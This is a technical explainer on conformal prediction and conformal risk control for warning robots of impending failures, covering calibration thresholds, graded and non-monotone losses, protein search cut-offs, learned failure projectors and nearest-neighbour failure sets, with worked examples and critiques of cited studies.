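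Rearranging the formula gives α = η/β, the setting that keeps failures without a warning to at most a share η of runs. For η = 1%, the quadcopter needs α ≈ 0.019 and at least 51 recorded crashes, while a robot that fails in 5% of runs needs α = 0.2 and only four recorded failures. Collecting these failures takes a similar number of runs, roughly 98 for the quadcopter and 80 for the other robot. However, four failures are a weak basis for estimating β. A robot with a true failure rate of 10% would show four or fewer failures in 80 runs about 9% of the time. Feldman and colleagues suggest using a cautious upper bound for β, which seems wise for any robot that rarely fails.

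Neither α nor αβ is the probability that a warning is correct. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 runs with β = 1%, misses exactly 10% of failures, and raises a false alarm in 20% of safe runs:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail | 90 | 10 |
| Safe runs | 1,980 | 7,920 |

Only 90 of the 2,070 warnings, or 4.3%, precede a failure. Of the 7,930 runs without a warning, 0.13% fail. Calibration on failures alone does not limit the number of false alarms, and an operator who sees mostly false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

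### Failures of different severity

So far every miss has counted the same. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to losses of different sizes. The user assigns each calibration failure a loss for every possible threshold. The loss could be 0 if the system recognises the failure, 0.2 if it misses a small spill and 1 if it misses a broken glass. It could also be the number of seconds by which a warning comes too late, up to some maximum. The threshold δ is then the lowest one for which

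(N × average loss + B) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss and α is now the allowed average loss per failure. If the failures are exchangeable, the expected loss on a new one is at most α.

To see why, suppose the user knew the loss of the new failure at every threshold. The user could pick the lowest threshold δ′ at which the average loss over all N + 1 failures is at most α. Because each failure is equally likely to be the new one, the expected loss of the new failure at δ′ is also at most α. The user does not know this loss, so the formula replaces it with the worst case, B. The resulting threshold is at least as high as δ′, and a higher threshold never increases the loss.

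The last step requires a monotone loss, one that never increases as the threshold rises. The maximum loss, B, must also be finite. Even if the threshold causes no loss on the calibration set, the condition requires B/(N + 1) ≤ α, so the user needs at least B/α − 1 failures. If a broken glass counted as 10 instead of 1, the minimum at α = 0.1 would be 99 failures, and with exactly 99, the threshold would have to cause no loss on any of them.

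With a loss of 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, the method reduces to the quantile rule. A threshold δ equal to the k-th smallest score misses N − k calibration failures, and the condition (N − k + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α is equivalent to k ≥ (1 − α)(N + 1). For N = 99 and α = 0.1, the method allows at most 0.1 × 100 − 1 = 9 misses, so δ is the 90th smallest score.

Suppose we apply the graded losses to the same 99 failures, and the 21 that look least like the failure representation are 6 broken glasses and 15 small spills. Missing all 21 gives a total loss of 6 + 15 × 0.2 = 9, exactly the allowed total, so δ drops to the 78th smallest score. The system now misses 21 calibration failures instead of 9, which should mean fewer false alarms.

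A user who cares mainly about broken glasses might be unhappy with this threshold. An average loss of at most 0.1 implies that missed broken glasses make up at most 10% of all failures. If broken glasses are a fifth of all failures, the system could miss half of them and still satisfy the condition. Calibrating the worst failures as a separate group limits their miss rate more reliably than giving them a larger loss.

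Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits how conservative the method can be. If the failures are independent and the losses vary smoothly enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(N + 1), which is 0.08 in the example. In one of their experiments, a neural network marked intestinal polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that it missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images with α = 0.1 and tested on another 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the average loss was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average met the 10% target, but the loss exceeded 10% in many individual splits, which the guarantee allows because it too is an average over calibration sets.

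### Losses that can rise and fall

Some losses that a user may want to limit, such as the share of warnings that are false, are not monotone. If one of five warnings is false, the share is 20%. A slightly higher threshold may add a correct warning, which lowers the share to 17%, and the next step may add a false one, which raises it to 29%. Conformal risk control can fail badly for such losses, and for some of them the expected loss comes arbitrarily close to B. One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but is only useful if the original loss is nearly monotone.

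*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem with hypothesis tests. The user first lists a finite set of candidate thresholds. For each one, the method uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the threshold's true average loss exceeds α, and it keeps the thresholds for which it can reject this hypothesis. The tests account for the number of candidates, so with confidence 1 − γ every threshold kept has a true average loss of at most α. If the method cannot reject any of the hypotheses, it returns no threshold.

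*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives a simple p-value for these tests. For losses between 0 and 1 and m calibration examples, it is exp(−2m(α − average loss)²) if the average loss is below α, and 1 otherwise. With 500 examples, α = 0.1 and an average loss of 0.04, the p-value is 0.027. If there are ten candidates and γ is 0.05, the simplest correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/10 = 0.005, so this threshold fails. The user can avoid the correction by testing the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, typically from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. Each test then uses the full 0.05, and this threshold passes if all the earlier ones did. *Learn then Test* uses a more complicated p-value, which is far better at low losses and is below 0.00001 in this example.

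For ordinary misses, testing in a fixed order with exact binomial p-values reproduces the high-confidence rule. With 100 failures, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a threshold passes if it misses at most four of them, so the procedure again selects the 96th smallest score.

The user can also choose any threshold that passes the tests, such as the one with the fewest false alarms on the same data. Choosing between finished scores in this way breaks the ordinary conformal guarantee, but here the confidence statement covers all the passing thresholds at once. The user can also set several limits together, such as 10% on misses and 20% on false alarms. However, the method requires independent examples, and usually more of them.

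*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) are among the newer attempts to extend conformal risk control to non-monotone losses.

### Thresholds for protein search

Biologists face a similar threshold problem when they search for proteins with a known function. *Functional protein mining with conformal guarantees* (Boger, Chithrananda et al., 2025) uses Protein-Vec, a neural network that turns each protein into a vector, so that a search can rank a database by similarity to a query protein. Nearly all of its similarity scores lie between 0.9995 and 1, so a biologist can't tell from a score of 0.9998 whether two proteins have the same function.

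They calibrated cut-offs on proteins that had entered the UniProt database after May 2022, to keep them separate from the network's training data. Two proteins matched if they belonged to exactly the same protein families. When they limited the average share of true matches missed to 10%, the cut-off removed 99% of the database on average. The share of returned proteins that are not matches is not a monotone loss, so they used *Learn then Test* to limit it to 10%. This cut-off was much stricter and returned only about a quarter of the true matches. They applied it to a bacterium with a minimal synthetic genome, in which nearly 20% of the protein-coding genes had no known function when the genome was first published. The search found matches for 39.6% of these genes.

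Boger and colleagues used a graded loss for enzymes, which biologists classify by four numbers of increasing detail. The loss ran from 0 for an exact match to 4 for an enzyme of a different class. They note that these values are arbitrary, and that someone who strongly wants to avoid the worst confusions could use 0, 1, 2, 4 and 100 instead. On proteins from the same data set as the calibration examples, the calibrated cut-off had an F1 score of 57.7%, compared with 51.0% and 52.0% for the two existing selection rules. On a harder data set, it scored 49.6%, compared with 49.5% for the better of the two rules.

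The last experiment by Boger and colleagues shows how narrowly the stated probability applies. They set a cut-off to miss 1% of matches in a database of protein families, then used it for a related task, filtering 2.3 million predicted protein structures before DALI, a slow but more accurate program, compared them in detail. The filter removed 31.5% of the structures. It missed 18.2% of DALI's strongest hits on average, and 71% for the worst query. They expect that calibrating on DALI's own scores would reduce these misses.

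## Similarity to a single failure image

The sweeping robot's user supplies a photograph of a failure at the start of a job, after the developers have finished training and calibration. Agrawal and colleagues, who presented the system at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, could not calibrate on the kind of failure the user would later choose, so they used pairs of images instead. In each pair, one image stands in for the user's photograph and the other for the robot's current state. Each pair is labeled by whether the two images are similar enough to count as the same failure. The threshold set from these pairs is then used for any photograph.

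### The failure projector

The score compares latent states only after another network has processed them. This network, the failure projector, has two layers and turns a latent state into 32 numbers. If P is the projector, z the current latent state and c the failure representation, the score is

s = −cos(P(z), P(c)).

Agrawal and colleagues first trained a projector for a simulated car, which drives at a constant 1 m/s in a square arena 3 m across and can only steer. Its world model, Dreamer, had learned from 4,000 recordings of random steering. A failure image shows the car at some place in the arena, and the car then has to stay at least 0.5 m from that place. The simulator records the car's position in every image, so the researchers could calculate how similar any two images ought to be:

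target similarity = max(1 − d²/√2, −1),

where d is the distance between the two positions in metres. Training minimises the squared difference between this target and the cosine similarity of the projected latent states. The target is 1 for the same position, 0.82 at 0.5 m, and −1 from about 1.7 m onwards.

For the real arm, they labelled 300 recordings and calculated the targets from the pixel coordinates of the objects on the table. The same distance in pixels covers more of the table far from the camera than close to it, so the forbidden region around a photographed arrangement may be wider at the back of the table than at the front.

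Without a projector, cosine similarity on the arm's images was noisy and did not reflect small changes in position. To compare two images, the researchers reduced each image's 256 patches to 384 numbers, each the norm of one coordinate over all patches. These numbers can't be negative, so the raw cosine can't fall below 0. The norm also ignores the order of the patches, so it preserves an object's position only to the extent that DINOv2 encodes it within each patch. Yet the projector starts from the same 384 numbers, plus three for the arm's pose, so some information about position must be present in them.

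*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes a similar problem in a simulation with two rooms. The straight-line distance between two latent states was a poor measure of the distance between the agent's positions, but a method that uses only each latent state's nearest neighbours recovered an accurate map of the rooms.

### Calibration on pairs

For the car, Agrawal and colleagues set aside 3,000 images with known positions and labelled a pair as similar if the positions were within ρ = 0.5 m of each other. (Their printed formula compares the squared distance with 0.5, which would make the radius 0.71 m, but they state 0.5 m in the text.) They applied class-conditional calibration, computing δ from the scores of the similar pairs alone. They chose α = 0.005, which requires at least 199 similar pairs. This is easy to meet because 3,000 images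 form almost 4.5 million pairs, although pairs that share an image are not independent. For the arm, they sampled pairs from 4,000 labelled images and set α to 0.1.

Agrawal and colleagues write on their project page that larger thresholds are less cautious. That is correct for a cut-off on the similarity itself, but a larger δ is more cautious.

The guarantee for a similar pair is also an average over failure images. If the projector works badly in one corner of the table, and that corner accounts for 5% of the similar pairs, a threshold with α = 0.1 could miss every failure there and still meet its target. A user who photographed chocolates in that corner would then have no protection.

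The user could guard against this by calibrating for the one photograph, which means arranging the objects in several ways that all count as the same failure, photographing each, and computing δ from the scores of those pictures alone. Nine pictures are enough for α = 0.1. However, the user would have to repeat this for every new job, losing much of the convenience of using a single photograph.

### A radius and a miss rate

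The user chooses ρ and α, and both change the size of the failure set. The radius ρ determines what is labelled a failure. The miss rate α determines how reliably the system has to recognise these failures. Agrawal and colleagues varied ρ in the car test (0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m) and α in the arm test (0.1 and 0.01). A larger ρ or a smaller α made the system keep a greater distance, and neither change required retraining.

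How much α matters depends on the accuracy of the projector. Suppose that ρ = 0.5 m, that the states within this radius are spread evenly over the disc, and that the score amounts to an estimate of the distance with a normally distributed error. The failure set then ends at the following estimated distances:

| Typical error of the estimate | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.47 m | 0.50 m |
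| 5 cm | 0.49 m | 0.56 m |
| 20 cm | 0.63 m | 0.86 m |

With a perfect projector, α hardly matters. At α = 0.1 the failure set is slightly smaller than the disc, and it misses only failures between 0.47 and 0.50 m from the photographed place, which most users would probably not mind. With a projector error of 20 cm, moving from α = 0.1 to 0.01 adds 23 cm, and some of the missed failures may lie well inside the disc. For the car's projector, an error of 0.05 in the similarity equals about 7 cm at a distance of 0.5 m.

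A user who wants the robot to keep further away should therefore increase ρ. Reducing α also tends to increase the distance, but by an amount that depends on the projector's errors, which the user usually does not know. In the middle row of the table, ρ = 0.5 m with α = 0.01 gives almost the same threshold as ρ = 0.58 m with α = 0.1, so the robot would behave almost identically. The first setting guarantees a 99% probability of recognising a state within 0.5 m, and the second guarantees a 90% probability of recognising one within 0.58 m.

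### The car without its projector

Agrawal and colleagues also trained a version for the car that used the raw latent states. They tested both versions on 50 failure images, comparing each version's classification of states as safe or unsafe with the correct answer from a numerical solution.

| | False-positive rate | Recall | Precision | Safe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without projector | 0.480 | 0.991 | 0.881 | 0.836 |
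| With projector | 0.082 | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.924 |

The safe rate is the share of 250 runs, all from states where failure was avoidable, in which the car did avoid it.

The paper does not define which class is positive, and the first column means opposite things depending on the answer. If unsafe states were positive, the version without the projector would raise false alarms in 48% of safe states. If safe states were positive, it would pass 48% of unsafe states as safe. The other columns settle the question. Let p be the share of positive states. Then

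precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate),

and solving for p gives 0.78 in both rows. The forbidden disc covers less than 9% of the arena, so 78% of the states can hardly be unsafe. For the full system with smaller discs, the same formula gives p = 0.85 at a radius of 0.4 m and 0.91 at 0.3 m, so p rises as the disc shrinks, as the share of safe states should. Safe states are therefore the positive class.

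Out of 1,000 states, about 220 would be unsafe. Without the projector, the system passes 106 of them as safe and raises 7 false alarms. With the projector, it passes 18 and raises 27 false alarms.

This is a large improvement, but it is odd that the raw similarity led to so many misses. Even with a poor score, a properly calibrated threshold should catch nearly all failures, though it would raise too many false alarms. Agrawal and colleagues do not explain how they set the threshold for this version. They may not have recalibrated it, or the errors may have arisen later, when they trained the safety value function on the raw similarity. The whole system works much better with the projector, but the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from ranking the states better.

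Two further versions had to avoid only one fixed place, the centre of the arena. The one that used a classifier labelled 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. The one that instead used the projected similarity to an image of the car at the centre mislabelled 8.0%, about twice as many. The full system, which accepts any failure image, mislabelled 8.2%, so letting the user choose the image added almost no misses. All three had safe rates between 90% and 93%.

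### Heading and direction of approach

The target similarity for the car depends only on position, so training does not push the projector to preserve heading. A position-only target is right for deciding whether the car is already too close to the photographed place, but it is not enough for deciding whether the car can still turn away. With a minimum turning radius of 0.8 m, a car heading straight for the photographed place has to start turning at least 1.02 m away, while a car heading directly away is safe at 0.51 m. A score that depends only on position is the same for both headings.

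Agrawal and colleagues use the projector only to compute the score, and they give the safety value function the full latent states. When they replaced the failure representation with its projection, the safe rate fell from 92.4% to 82.8%. When they projected the current state as well, it fell to 50.4%.

The user's photograph may also show something that matters to the user but that the projector doesn't represent. Suppose the objects on the table were knives and the photograph showed one pointing at a person. With a projector trained on position, the system would keep knives away from that spot whichever way they pointed, and would allow a knife to point at the person from anywhere else.

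Cosine similarity is also symmetric, meaning cos(z, c) = cos(c, z), but the number of steps between two states often depends on the direction. For example, a push can tip over an upright cup but can't set it upright again. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric distance can equal the number of steps when that number depends on direction. Switching from cosine similarity to another symmetric measure is unlikely to help. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) compares cosine similarity with squared Euclidean distance in 421 settings. Neither measure estimates whether the target state is reachable, and planning works over the same range with either one for four of the five encoders.

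Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trains an encoder with a directed distance. The distance from x to y is the sum over all coordinates of max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ). From x = (0, 0) to y = (1, −3) it is 1, and from y back to x it is 3. The encoder learns to make the distance from one state to another short if the second often follows the first in the same recording. In the recordings, a tipped cup never becomes upright again, so the distance from tipped to upright becomes large.

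Hu tested this in four small simulations, each with one kind of irreversible event, such as a cup tipping over or a pendulum falling. Hu ranked steps by the distance back and measured how often an irreversible step ranked above a reversible one. With the directed distance, this happened in 95% to 100% of comparisons. With a symmetric distance and otherwise identical training, the rate was 79% to 86% in three simulations and 43% in the pendulum simulation, which is worse than chance.

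A directed distance from the current state to the failure representation could replace −cos in the score, and the quantile rule would apply without changes. The labels would have to change because "within 0.5 m" is symmetric. They might instead record whether the failure can follow within two seconds. Hu measured how hard steps are to undo and did not use failure images, so how well this would work is unknown.

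Straight-line distance also does not account for obstacles. If a wall separates the car from the forbidden place, the car may be 0.3 m away and still need many steps to get there. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports this problem in planning towards a goal. Planning succeeded in 88% of cases with the measure that best predicted spatial distance, and in 98% with one that predicted it less well but more closely matched the number of steps.

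### The hazard and its background

A photograph of misplaced chocolates also shows the table, the lighting and probably part of the arm, and the encoder processes all of it, although the user cares only about the chocolates. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) examined the latent states of three image encoders, including DINOv2, in a simulated maze and found that their direction of greatest variation mainly reflected the background and layout. The paper also tested DINO-WM, the sweeping robot's world model, on reaching goals given as images. It succeeded in 80% of trials with the familiar background and in 48% to 72% with new ones. *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning* (2026) adds that movement elsewhere in the scene can change the distance to a goal image even if the agent and the goal stay still.

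The projector should reduce this problem because its training targets do not depend on the background. However, it can learn to ignore the background only from images in which the background varies. If all the labelled recordings show the same table under the same lamps, training does not penalise a projector that reacts to a new tablecloth. Toso and colleagues instead trained an additional network, without position labels, to place states close together if they are likely to develop in the same way. In the maze, the average success rate with this network did not fall when the background changed.

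One photograph may also fail to show the hazard completely. *Visual-RRT* (2026), a method for moving a robot into a pose shown in an image, sometimes ended in a wrong pose that looked identical to the target pose from the camera's position. In some cases, the robot's own body hid the joints that differed. The sweeping robot would have the same problem if the brush hid a chocolate from the camera, though a second camera would often solve it.

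Even if a hazard is visible, the encoder may discard it, and a projector cannot then recover it. Mootz and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with a ball and a movable block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. Their filter used a classifier on top of an unchanged world model, a design they group with the failure projector. It did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair, because the world model's latent state contained almost no information about the block.

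This filter, calibrated with α = 0.02, missed 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. A separate encoder trained on the safety labels distinguished 86% of the pairs. The world model in this test was trained only on recordings of the maze. DINOv2, trained on a much wider range of images, may be less likely to fail to represent an object at all.

### Dense labels and familiar images

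Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the projector needs dense labels, since training requires a target similarity for every pair. In both tests, the targets came from coordinates. This weakens the case for failure images somewhat, because a team that can label the objects' positions in 300 recordings could also train a network to locate the objects and let the user mark a forbidden region on a map. A photograph is probably still more convenient for the user. The method would be most valuable for failures without obvious coordinates, such as a torn bag or spilled powder, but people would then have to judge the similarity of many pairs. The researchers suggest looking for ways to learn a similarity measure from fewer labels.

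The researchers trained the safety value function using failure images chosen at random from the world model's training data, and the method is only meant for photographs that resemble that data. When they used only nine representative images instead, and replaced the user's image with the nearest of the nine at run time, the share of unsafe states classified as safe rose from 8.2% to 22.1%.

The system does not report an error when it is given an unfamiliar photograph. If someone showed the sweeping robot a picture of a broken glass, the projector would still output 32 numbers, and the system would compare their similarity with a threshold calibrated on chocolates. The stated 10% miss rate would not apply to broken glass, but the user could not tell this from the score.

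## Distance to a collection of recorded failures

The sweeping robot compares each state with one photograph. A robot with many recorded failures can compare each state with all of them and use the closest match. Feldman and colleagues (*IEEE Transactions on Robotics*, 2026) use the states at which a person watching the robot stopped its unsafe runs. Nobody has to define safety in coordinates or provide a target similarity for every pair of images, as the failure projector required.

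Call the recorded failures x₁, …, x_N. The score of a new state x is its distance to the nearest of them,

s(x) = minᵢ d(xᵢ, x),

and the system treats x as a failure if s(x) ≤ δ. Here d can be the ordinary straight-line distance, minus the cosine similarity, or even a measure that depends on direction, such as Hu's.

The simplest way to set δ would be to divide the failures into two groups, one for examples and one for calibration. With 25 failures, a team might use 15 as examples and calibrate on 10, but then it could not guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or about 9%. Calibrating on all 25 would lower that limit to 1/26, or about 4%. Using every failure for both purposes takes care, because each failure is at distance zero from itself. If the team scored the failures against the whole collection, every score would be zero, and the system would recognise only exact repeats.

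### Full conformal prediction

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this by treating the new state x exactly like the recorded ones. The team adds x to the N recorded failures and computes the distance from each of the N + 1 states to the nearest of the other N. It counts x as a failure if the distance for x is at most the k-th smallest of the other N distances, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ as before. If x is a failure and is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the N + 1 distances are also exchangeable, because each is calculated the same way. The rank argument then gives a coverage of at least k/(N + 1). Shafer and Vovk describe this procedure for any score that does not depend on the order of the old examples.

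Full conformal prediction usually takes a lot of computation. If the score comes from a trained model, the training data has to include the new example, so the team would have to retrain the model for every new state, perhaps many times a second on a moving robot. But Bian and Barber (2022) write in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that the full version generally gives more precise predictions than the split version, because it holds back no data.

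### A threshold computed in advance

Feldman and colleagues proved that with nearest-neighbour distances a single threshold, computed before the robot moves, is enough.

Let aᵢ be the distance from the recorded failure xᵢ to the nearest other recorded failure. When x joins the collection, it may become the nearest neighbour of xᵢ, and then this distance shrinks. Otherwise it stays the same. The new distance is

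min(aᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)) ≤ aᵢ.

Since none of the N distances can grow, their k-th smallest cannot grow either. Now set

δ = the k-th smallest of a₁, …, a_N.

If the full procedure flags x as a failure, then s(x) is at most the k-th smallest of the shortened distances, and hence at most δ. The fixed threshold therefore flags every failure that the full procedure flags, and its coverage is at least 1 − α.

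If d is symmetric, the fixed threshold does not enlarge the failure set. The score s(x) is the smallest distance between x and any recorded failure, so it can't exceed d(x, xᵢ). Therefore s(x) ≤ aᵢ exactly when s(x) ≤ min(aᵢ, d(x, xᵢ)). This means x has the same rank among the shortened distances as among the original ones, so both procedures give the same decision.

There is also an upper limit on the coverage, which depends on how many scores can tie. Two failures that are each other's nearest neighbours always have the same score. If d is symmetric and no two pairs of failures are exactly the same distance apart, a new failure can tie with at most one recorded failure. The coverage is then at most (k + 1)/(N + 1), which never exceeds

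1 − α + 2/(N + 1).

With 25 failures and α = 0.2, k is 21, and the average coverage lies between 21/26 and 22/26, or 81% and 85%.

The failure set is a union of balls of radius δ, one around each recorded failure. A state inside any of these balls counts as a failure. This makes the set easy to draw and inspect, at least in two or three dimensions.

### An example in a corridor

Suppose a drone flies along a corridor 12 m long, and a person has stopped nine flights at these (invented) positions:

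| Position (m) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest other failure (m) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

For α = 0.2, k is 8, and the eighth smallest distance is 0.7 m. Each ball is an interval that extends 0.7 m to either side of a failure. Together the balls cover the corridor from 0.3 to 2.6 m, from 3.3 to 6.0 m and from 8.3 to 9.7 m.

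A drone at 7.0 m is 1.7 m from the nearest recorded failure. This is more than the threshold of 0.7 m, the eighth smallest distance in the table, so the system does not treat the drone's position as a failure. The full procedure would add 7.0 m to the list, which would reduce the last distance in the table from 3.7 to 2.0 m but leave the eighth smallest at 0.7 m, so the decision would be the same. For α = 0.1, the threshold is the ninth smallest distance, which is 3.7 m when computed in advance and 2.0 m with the new position included. The drone's distance of 1.7 m is below both, so its position counts as a failure either way.

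At α = 0.1 the failure set covers the entire corridor. Every ball has the same radius, so the isolated failure at 9.0 m enlarges the balls around all the others. With a larger sample of 19 failures and the same α, the threshold would be the second-largest distance, and one isolated failure could no longer determine it.

The choice of units also matters when a state mixes different quantities. A drone's state may contain positions in metres and angles in radians, and measuring the positions in centimetres would change which failure is nearest. The guarantee holds in any units, but the number of false alarms can change a lot.

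### Subtracting the distance to safe examples

The runs that nobody stopped supply examples of safe states, y₁, …, y_M, at no extra cost. Feldman and colleagues use them in a second version of the score:

s(x) = minᵢ d(xᵢ, x) − minⱼ d(yⱼ, x).

The score is negative when the nearest failure is closer than the nearest safe example. Shafer and Vovk's tutorial includes a closely related score, the distance to the nearest example with the same label divided by the distance to the nearest example with a different label.

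The threshold rule hardly changes. For each recorded failure, the team takes the distance to the nearest other failure, subtracts the distance to the nearest safe example, and again uses the k-th smallest result as δ. Adding x to the failures can shorten the distance to the nearest failure but does not affect the distance to the nearest safe example, so the proof of the lower bound still holds.

Suppose the corridor also has safe examples at 3.0, 7.0 and 8.0 m. For α = 0.2, δ is now −0.7, and the failure set runs from the start of the corridor to 2.1 m, from 3.85 to 5.8 m, and from 8.85 m to the end. This failure set leaves more room around the known safe positions, but it also includes both ends of the corridor, where nobody recorded a safe state. This version therefore needs safe examples from everywhere the robot is supposed to go. At α = 0.1, the whole corridor still counts as unsafe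 because of the isolated failure.

With squared straight-line distances, the region has flat sides. A state x belongs to the part of the failure set around xᵢ if ‖xᵢ − x‖² − ‖yⱼ − x‖² ≤ δ for every safe example yⱼ. The two ‖x‖² terms cancel, which leaves

2(yⱼ − xᵢ) · x ≤ δ + ‖yⱼ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖².

This condition is linear in x, so each safe example excludes everything beyond a flat boundary. The failure set is then a union of N polyhedra instead of N balls, and a controller can handle linear conditions easily.

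Density estimation gives a reason to expect this score to separate failures from safe states well. One can estimate how common failures are near x by placing a bell curve on each recorded failure and adding up the curves. If the curves are narrow enough, the nearest failure dominates the sum, and the logarithm of the estimate is roughly a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to that failure. The same holds for safe states, so the difference between the two squared distances approximates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, up to scale and an added constant. The likelihood ratio would give the best possible test if the true distributions were known. With 25 failures the estimates are crude, so this argument motivates the score without proving that it works well.

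Feldman and colleagues also give an upper limit on the coverage of this version, 1 − α + 1/(N + 1) + 1/N. They prove it by picking out the failures furthest from their neighbours and assuming that the new state is no more likely than any other to be close to them. That assumption seems wrong, because isolated failures are the ones with room for a closer neighbour. In their simulations, the average coverage still stayed below the limit. The lower bound, which matters for safety, does not depend on this assumption.

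### Learned features

The method can also compare images by passing each one through an encoder or other function φ and measuring the distance between φ(xᵢ) and φ(x). As with any score, the developers must train φ without the failures used for calibration. They can train it on safe runs and keep all the failures for setting the threshold, because the guarantee depends only on comparing failures with other failures.

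*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* applies this to a simulated aircraft manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way and then the other. A flight became unsafe when the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. Here φ was a linear model, fitted to safe flights, that predicted the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from its three latest measurements. The recorded failures came from 50 unsafe flights, 0.25 seconds before each reached the limit, so that a warning would leave the pilot some time to react. The miss rate stayed within the bound, and using the predictions caused fewer false alarms than using the raw measurements. A score based directly on the predicted acceleration did better still, but only because the researchers knew that acceleration was the danger, so no such score is available for a hazard that people recognise but cannot write down.

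### From single states to whole runs

The guarantee so far covers a single new failure, but a warning system checks hundreds of states in each run, and successive states are not exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* also mentions this problem.

Feldman and colleagues avoid the problem by taking only one state from each unsafe run, the one at which the person stopped it. If the runs are independent, so are the stopping states, however strongly the states within a run depend on each other. A new unsafe run also has exactly one stopping state, which comes from the same distribution. Therefore

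P(no warning in the whole run | the run becomes unsafe)
≤ P(no warning at the stopping state | the run becomes unsafe) ≤ α.

Checking more states can only add warnings, so limiting missed failures requires no correction for the number of checks. But each additional check of a safe run is another chance of a false alarm, so a threshold that rarely flags a single safe state may still flag many safe runs.

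"Unsafe" means whatever the person labeling the runs would have stopped. If two people label the runs, Feldman and colleagues suggest computing a failure set from each person's recordings and checking what share of the other person's failures it contains. If the share is well below 1 − α, the two disagree about what is unsafe. The team can then keep both sets and warn when a state enters either one.

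### Tests of the warnings

The first test used the simulated quadcopter that had crashed in 52% of its original runs. It flew in a room with four obstacles, and its state was nine numbers, three each for position, orientation and velocity. The researchers gave the warning system 25 recorded crashes, set α = 0.2, and made 50 test runs, none of which ended in a collision. The αβ bound would have allowed about five. The result was probably better partly because the bound accounts for only the stopping state, while the system had many earlier chances to warn.

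The scores met the bound, as the theory requires, whether they used only the failures, only the safe examples, or both. Using both led to the fewest false alarms. The score that used only safe examples did badly because a new run could start far from every recorded safe run and still be harmless.

They compared the method with three standard classifiers: random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, each with and without extra weight for the rarer class. To control the miss rate of these classifiers, they trained each one on 15 of the crashes and calibrated it on the other 10. The nearest-neighbour method raised fewer false alarms than all of them except the random forest with extra weight, which did about equally well. Part of this advantage probably arises because it can use all 25 crashes for both purposes. A team with several hundred failures would lose much less by setting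 some aside for calibration, and a stronger classifier might then be the better choice.

In the image-based test, a neural network used a camera to steer a quadcopter through a gate in a simulator built from photographs of a real room. One of the researchers watched 200 runs and stopped 45 in which the quadcopter seemed unlikely to get through. Each image had 50 × 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers, which φ reduced to 400. The researchers tried four versions of φ: principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the images vary most; a nonlinear version of PCA; an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and reconstruct images; and the ready-made CLIP encoder. They fitted the first three only to safe runs.

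When the test was repeated with 20 random splits, each using 30 unsafe and 100 safe runs to set up the system, the average miss rate stayed below α with every version of φ. Both kinds of PCA caused fewer false alarms than the autoencoder or CLIP, so with this little data a simple method fitted to the task worked better than a large general-purpose encoder. That result may not carry over to other tasks, because PCA performed poorly compared with the predictive model on the simulated aircraft. All four versions of φ took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for a moving robot.

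### Steering away from the failure set

Feldman and colleagues also used the failure set to change the drone's behavior. In a simulation with α = 0.1 and 25 recorded crashes, forbidding the controller to enter the set reduced the collision rate from 52% to 32%, and penalizing entry instead reduced it to 30%. The remaining crashes clustered around the corners of the obstacles.

The 90% coverage describes the original controller's failures, not the new controller's, which are different. If the new controller obeys the constraint perfectly, all its remaining crashes happen at states outside the failure set, so the set covers none of them.

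Their own approach leaves the original controller, which plans 20 steps ahead, in control for as long as possible. When the plan enters the failure set, a backup controller takes over, finds the nearest recorded safe run that stays out of the set, and steers towards it. To stay outside a polyhedron, the drone only has to be beyond one of its faces, so the backup controller adds one linear constraint for each recorded failure. The original controller resumes once the drone is close to the safe run and the predicted moment of danger has passed, or after a time limit.

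Until the first warning, the drone behaves as it did when the person labelled the runs, so the guarantee on warnings still applies. No theorem covers what happens next, because the backup mode may itself crash. If the backup mode never crashed, the collision rate would be at most αβ, which is 5.2% here. In 50 simulated runs, the rate was 14%, far below the original 52% but nearly three times the 5.2% bound. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 calibration sets and ten values of α, the collision rates roughly followed αβ. They call this a heuristic guarantee, which means the bound may fail for a different robot or a worse backup controller.

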